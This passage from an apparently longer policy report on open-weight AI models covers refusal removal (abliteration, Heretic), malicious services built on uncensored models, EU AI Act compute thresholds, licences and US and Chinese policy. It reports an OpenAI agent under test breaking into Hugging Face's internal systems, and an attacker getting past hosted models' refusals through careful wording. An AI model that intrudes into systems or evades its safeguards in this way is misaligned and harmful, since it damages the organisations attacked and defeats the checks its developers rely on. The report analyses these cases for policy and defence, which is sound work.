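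Neither study gives a total for mixture-of-experts models, but the data from Lin and colleagues can be used to estimate a rough upper limit. Of the 5,294 models for which they had configuration files, 4,531 were listed as Llama, Mistral or Qwen2. These labels normally indicate dense models, since mixture-of-experts relatives such as Mixtral have their own labels. At most about 14 per cent of this group could therefore have been mixtures of experts in early 2025. The share may have risen since, as more developers have adopted the design.

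Most altered models are also far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. 10a Labs found that 41 per cent of entries had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on many laptops. The growing count shows that removing refusals has become easy and common, but most of these models have far less hacking ability than governments measured in the largest ones.

### Documented malicious use

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend a model with its refusals removed. It classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used lawfully or harmfully. The number of new projects began to rise in mid-2025, before Heretic came out. 10a Labs links the rise to Ollama, which lets a developer install a model with one command. Convenience seems to have mattered more than the number of altered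 models available.

A published tool is evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that anyone has used it in an attack. Lin and colleagues found evidence closer to actual use when they searched seven directories of AI services. They identified 52 web services running on models without safeguards, including services for sexual role-play, uncensored chat and writing malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. Some of the role-play material made with such models involved the sexual abuse of children. Producing it takes no advanced technical ability, so tests of hacking or biology would miss this harm.

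The table compares these findings with two cases that involved particular models.

| Case | Who identified the model | Model | Were safeguards removed? | Did the model make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT, a tool sold on criminal forums | Earlier reports cited by Lin and colleagues | GPT-J (dense, open) | It had none | Unknown |
| 52 web services | Lin and colleagues | 98 open models | Yes, or they had none | Probably, since mainstream hosts forbid much of this content |
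| Two hacking tools on GitHub | 10a Labs | Dolphin 2.6 Mixtral (mixture-of-experts, open) | Yes | Unknown; 10a Labs identifies no victims |
| A real intrusion by an inexperienced attacker | Lawfare | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 (closed) | No | Apparently yes |

The last case, which Lawfare describes, is the best evidence in the table that a model supplied skills an attacker lacked, but the attacker used hosted models. The attacker avoided most refusals by wording requests carefully. The article argues that a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now do the same job, which is plausible given the test results for open models but is still a prediction.

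Warnings about GLM-5.2 also went further than the evidence of its use. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), an analyst at the security company Halcyon said criminals could use the model to build their own phishing and fraud tools instead of buying them. Another researcher in the article said much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was still poor, and most criminals lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

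Demonstrations, like the government tests on cyber ranges, don't add to the number of known crimes, although they can look like cases of misuse in news coverage. In April 2026, the counterterrorism research centre NCITE demonstrated models with their refusals removed to members of the US House of Representatives, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The demonstration showed that such models are available and comply with requests.

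### GLM-5.2 and the Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent system broke into its internal systems and carried out more than 17,000 recorded actions. Staff wanted other AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys.

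Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the attack data with leading models through commercial APIs. The work required them to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a text-only model, on the company's own servers, which also kept the attack data and credentials inside the company. Hugging Face says the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

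*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a later account, identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the staff used a 4-bit quantized version of GLM-5.2. At that precision, its 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB, which fits on one server with eight 80 GB processors. Open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, helped decipher most of the attacker's encrypted commands, according to Hugging Face's timeline as quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

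This is good evidence that an open-weight model helped in a real emergency after hosted models had failed. It doesn't support the headline of Wei's (2026) opinion article, *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*. Hugging Face credits a separate AI-assisted alert system with detecting the intrusion and says GLM-5.2 was used to analyse the logs. Staff were already acting to stop the attack when they recovered some of those logs.

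The account has other limits. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and the company published no measure of how many mistakes GLM-5.2 made. A hosted provider could have avoided the problem by approving the security team in advance, although the team would still have had to send sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves.

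GLM-5.2's willingness to handle malicious code is consistent with CAISI's finding that it refused none of the exploit tasks.

### Research and commercial benefits

Much of the safety research described earlier would have been impossible through an ordinary API. Researchers needed the weights to switch off individual experts, retrain models to measure the worst case, and compare internal routing before and after an attack. Lin and colleagues had to run altered models to check whether their labels were accurate. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by Hall, says that some closed providers give special access to people who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

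Some of this research has also helped people remove safeguards. Abliteration grew out of the discovery that a model's refusals depend largely on one direction in its internal vectors. This discovery helps explain why safety training is fragile. With Heretic, people can now exploit that weakness without understanding it. The benefits of such research, including the experimental routing defences, are harder to count than the altered models.

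Hugging Face reports that more than 30 per cent of the 500 largest US companies have verified accounts on its site. That shows interest, but not that the companies are doing useful work with the models. Vercel's traffic is better evidence of commercial benefit, because businesses are paying to use open models in their applications.

### Why reported cases are a biased sample

A company that hosts a model can investigate suspicious requests and publish what it finds. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers' growing use of AI for reconnaissance, deception and malware in late 2025. There are no such reports for copies that people run privately, and some hosts don't look for misuse either. The Strategist describes services that offer uncensored models, accept cryptocurrency and advertise that they keep no logs.

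This difference can badly distort a comparison. If 20 per cent of misuse on hosted services became public but only 1 per cent of misuse on private copies did, 40 reported cases involving hosted models and two involving private copies would each correspond to 200 actual cases. Nobody can correct the published counts this way, because the real detection rates are unknown.

The intrusion at Hugging Face shows how hard it can be to identify a model from its actions. When the company published its first account, it had thousands of the attacker's commands but couldn't tell whether they came from a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight one. The attacker turned out to be an agent that OpenAI was testing, and OpenAI published its own account. If a criminal group had run a private copy of an open-weight model, no developer would have had records to check.

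Private misuse leaves some traces. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums, including instructions for building cheap substitutes for commercial criminal tools. Police may also find a model on a seized computer, and malware may contain the address of the model it uses. People who advertise or make mistakes are more likely to leave these traces, so careful attackers are probably under-represented.

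The lack of a serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the weeks after its release is therefore only weak evidence that criminals weren't using it. Its high test scores are also weak evidence that they were, because an attacker still needs a target, a way to profit and enough skill to direct the model, and may already have tools that work well enough.

Researchers could measure whether a particular kind of attack becomes more frequent after a major open-weight release, without identifying which model the attackers used. They would have to account for new closed models, newly disclosed software flaws and changes in how victims report attacks, all of which can occur in the same few months.

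## Licences and laws

A developer can't see who is running a private copy of its model, but it can use a licence to set conditions on how the weights are used. Governments can also impose duties on the developer, companies that host the model and people who modify it. Licences and laws both work best against organisations that can be identified and located and that have money to lose.

### Licence terms

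MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that programmers have used for decades. They let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work as long as they include the copyright notice and licence text, and the developer accepts no liability. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 under MIT.

Meta released Llama 4 under its own licence, the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*. A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the release, so the clause affects a few existing rivals but not a start-up that grows later. People who build on Llama must also display "Built with Llama", and if they use it to train a model that they distribute, that model's name must begin with "Llama".

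Meta doesn't license its multimodal models, including both Llama 4 models, to people who live in the European Union or companies based there. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a company based outside the EU may still have its EU staff work with the models and may sell products containing them to European customers. Meta attributed the exclusion to "regulatory uncertainties" about EU law, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama-4 models, leaves EU out in the cold*, so it wasn't a measure against misuse.

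Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Moonshot AI (2025) released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with the added condition that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the name "Kimi K2". Under the K3 licence, quoted by Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a business that sells access to the model must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any 12 months. K3.1 Pro has a similar condition for hosts. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*, almost every cloud platform that resells models is over the limit, because all of a host's revenue counts, not just what it earns from Kimi.

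The last column of the table applies the European Commission's test of an open-source licence, which affects a developer's duties under EU law.

| Licence | Main conditions | Passes the EU licence test? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices | Yes |
| Kimi K2 (modified MIT) | Large products display the name | Probably, because the Commission allows attribution rules |
| Kimi K3 | Larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement | No |
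| Llama 4 | No EU-based licensees for multimodal models; limit of 700 million users; list of banned uses | No |

### Whether licences limit misuse

Llama 4's licence includes an acceptable use policy. Among other things, Meta forbids using Llama 4 for fake reviews or with tools designed to produce unlawful content. It also forbids using Llama to operate critical infrastructure, so an electricity company may not use it to manage a city's grid. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences have no list of banned uses.

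To enforce the policy, Meta would have to discover a violation, identify the person responsible and go to court, but it says it can't see what people type into downloaded models or what the models produce. The electricity company will probably obey anyway, because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. A fraudster is already breaking criminal law and risks little more by breaking a licence. The policy therefore restricts lawful users much more than criminals.

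Moonshot's hosting clause is mainly a way to share in other companies' revenue. Moonshot could also use it to improve safety, by requiring filters or monitoring in its agreements with large hosts, but neither appears in the clause. None of these licences is a serious obstacle to deliberate misuse of a private copy.

### What the EU requires of developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has specific rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them. As a rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training Llama 4 Scout took about 40 times that many operations.

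The company that puts a model on the EU market under its own name is its provider, even if the model is free. When a developer uploads weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer is the provider and the site is not. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the basic duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their products
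- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere

A provider of an open-source model doesn't have to do the first two or appoint a representative. To qualify, it must publish the weights along with information about the architecture and use, and its licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The European Commission says a model doesn't qualify if its licence sets limits based on user numbers or requires a separate commercial licence, which rules out Llama 4 and Kimi K3. A provider can sell optional services, such as a premium version, alongside the free weights. It can also ban dangerous uses in the licence if the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate.

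The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must also test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced models despite crossing the threshold, but can't avoid the classification by pointing to safeguards such as trained refusals.

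These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025, including Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps the 10²⁵ threshold, the basic duties and the open-source exemption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the amendments took effect on 27 July. The firm dates the Commission's guidelines to 18 July 2026, but the document itself is dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

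### The computing threshold for mixture-of-experts models

The Commission gives the usual estimate of training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, only for some dense models. Its general method is to count the operations that training actually performs, so the table uses active parameters.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
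| Kimi K2 (text only) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (unreleased) | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ |

Only Behemoth is above the threshold. Using Scout's total parameters by mistake would give 2.6 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put it above as well.

The Commission also accepts estimates based on processor time. Meta used 5.0 million H100-hours for Scout. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and the 50 per cent utilisation that the Commission assumes in an example, this comes to 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the first estimate but still below the threshold.

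Kimi K3, with 104 billion active parameters, would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. Moonshot hasn't published K3's token count. If it used K2's 15.5 trillion, pre-training alone would take 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and post-training, which also counts, could raise the total above the threshold. With Scout's 40 trillion tokens, K3 would reach 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. K3 is therefore probably above the threshold, in which case even an MIT licence wouldn't exempt Moonshot from the documentation duties.

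Models that activate fewer parameters can train on many more tokens before crossing the threshold. GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, would cross it after about 42 trillion tokens, and gpt-oss-120b after about 325 trillion. GLM-5.3 could therefore be below the threshold despite its strong hacking ability. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

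The threshold may change. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments wanted an update and that tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. A higher threshold would exempt more developers from the extra duties, but it would miss more of the capable models that activate few parameters.

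#### Distillation and synthetic data

Developers don't have to count the computation used to train a teacher model, so Meta can leave Behemoth's 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations out of Maverick's total. They do have to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, including any they discard, unless the data is publicly available. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts.

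These rules leave some doubt about Maverick, which learned from Behemoth's probabilities for each token. Running a model without training it takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token. Running Behemoth over all of Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would therefore take

2 × 288 billion × 22 trillion ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations

which is above the threshold by itself. Meta did most of the distillation while it was pre-training Behemoth, so most of this computation was also part of training the teacher and probably doesn't count. A developer that ran a finished teacher over the same data might have to count it all.

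### When a modifier becomes a provider

A person or company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models.

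Modifiers who pass the test must document only their own changes and new data. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and take on the extra safety duties. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently pass the test. A Commission spokesperson says in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that many European businesses adapt existing models and shouldn't face the full set of duties for small changes.

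The test reasonably leaves out a company adapting a model to legal work, but it also leaves out people who remove refusals. A third of Scout's training compute would train it on about 13 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 5,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes 5 million tokens, about 2.7 million times less. Editing the weights directly involves no training.

Even a well-funded attacker could stay below the limit. For a model such as K3, a modifier would probably have to use the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed implied by Meta's figures for Scout, that is about 4 million H100-hours, or $10 million at $2.50 an hour. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, who adds dangerous skills to gpt-oss, has a seven-figure budget, which is less than $10 million.

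The one-third test is only a guide, so the Commission could argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. It would still have to show that whoever altered the model had put it on the EU market as part of a commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads an altered model under a pseudonym may not meet that condition, and may be impossible to find.

The Commission counts a developer's own later versions as the same model if they are built from the same large pre-training run, so Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro are probably one model under the Act, as are GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. A provider of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing it throughout its life, so Moonshot couldn't rely on K3's original risk assessment after adding new skills.

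### What authorities can enforce after release

The European Commission can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can check a developer's documents, copyright policy and safety tests long after the weights are public.

Other duties become much less useful once a model's weights are released. The Commission can order a developer to stop distributing a model, but neither can retrieve copies already downloaded. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless when anyone can download them. A developer must report serious incidents, but it has no logs from private copies and may never learn of incidents involving them.

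A developer could try to avoid the rules by excluding the EU market. If the exclusion is clear, a company that builds the model into a product for sale in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. Meta's exclusion probably doesn't shift that role, because Meta lets companies based elsewhere sell products containing Llama 4 in the EU.

A company that offers a chatbot based on an open-weight model has its own duties under the Act, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI. These duties don't apply to someone who runs a model for purely personal use, although using one for fraud or hacking is still a crime.

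The July 2026 amendments ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The ban covers open-source systems too. According to a legal briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers break the law if a system can foreseeably produce such material "without significant technical modification" and lacks "reasonable and adequate safeguards". It isn't clear whether removing refusals with a single command counts as a significant modification. If it doesn't, the developer of an image generator may have to build safeguards that are harder to remove. The ban matters less for models such as Llama 4, which produce only text and code.

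The EU can best reduce misuse before a developer publishes the weights. The Commission justifies the one-third test partly by arguing that the original developer can't foresee the risks of such large modifications. Refusal removal is cheap and common, so by the same reasoning a developer can foresee it and should include it in the risk assessment. A worst-case fine-tuning test like OpenAI's would be one way to do this, although the guidelines don't explicitly require it.

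### The United States

The United States relies on voluntary testing before release, and developers don't have to act on the results. Moonshot, for example, released K3's weights even though CAISI and AISI had found its safeguards weak.

Export controls are compulsory, but they work better on physical goods and secrets than on public files. The US government can restrict sales of advanced processors to China, which makes training harder there, and transfers of weights that a company keeps private. But US export rules have long excluded published software. A January 2025 rule would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open ones, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

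Action against Chinese models has mostly restricted their use by government. In 2025, several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. A wider ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting Chinese models. It would be easiest to enforce against a model like K3, because large hosts have to sign an agreement with Moonshot, which officials could prohibit, whereas a company can host a model under an MIT licence without contacting the developer. Under either licence, a ban would do little about copies on private servers. It would also hinder defenders, since Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate an intrusion after American models had refused to help.

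### China's debate

China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, focus on services offered to the public inside the country. Providers may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules do little to control what someone abroad does with downloaded weights.

By mid-2026, researchers thought the Chinese government might go further. Open models were central to China's technology strategy, but they were approaching the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Claude Mythos. *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher at the University of California San Diego, as saying that China might decide such models were "too dangerous to be released, especially in open form".

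This was a prediction, not a report of government plans. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights in August and Moonshot cut hacking data from K3.1 Pro in the autumn, but both still released their models. K3.1 Pro's weights appeared in November, so any ban on open releases would have had to come after that.

### The arguments over open release

The main argument for restricting open releases is that a release can't be undone. Because a model's refusals are easy to remove, regulators would also have to assume that anyone can use all the knowledge stored in it.

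The best reply in Hall's article comes from Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who argues that restricting American developers won't keep malicious users from getting such models if comparable ones are freely available elsewhere. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, especially since the most capable open models are now Chinese. It is weaker against an agreement between the US and China, because very few companies can train models at this level. Even a delay of a few months would give defenders time to repair software, though the two governments would have to agree on which models to delay and how to check compliance.

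Supporters of openness also argue that restrictions concentrate power. Stoica questions whether a few companies should control the most powerful AI systems. With open weights, a hospital, a university or a small country can run a model without depending on a foreign company's prices and rules. Safety researchers and security teams also rely on access to the weights.

The strongest reply is that many of these benefits don't require immediate release to everyone. Developers could give vetted researchers and defenders early access to the weights while the public uses slightly older models. This would preserve much of the value for research and security, but the developer or a government would still decide who counts as trustworthy. An independent body could decide instead, but it would need clear criteria and an appeals process.

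Some researchers would rather regulate the systems around a model than the model itself. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, points to the permissions an AI agent receives and whether it runs in an isolated environment. Rules on these could prevent accidents at companies that follow them, whether their models are open or closed, but they wouldn't stop attackers, who choose their own software and permissions.
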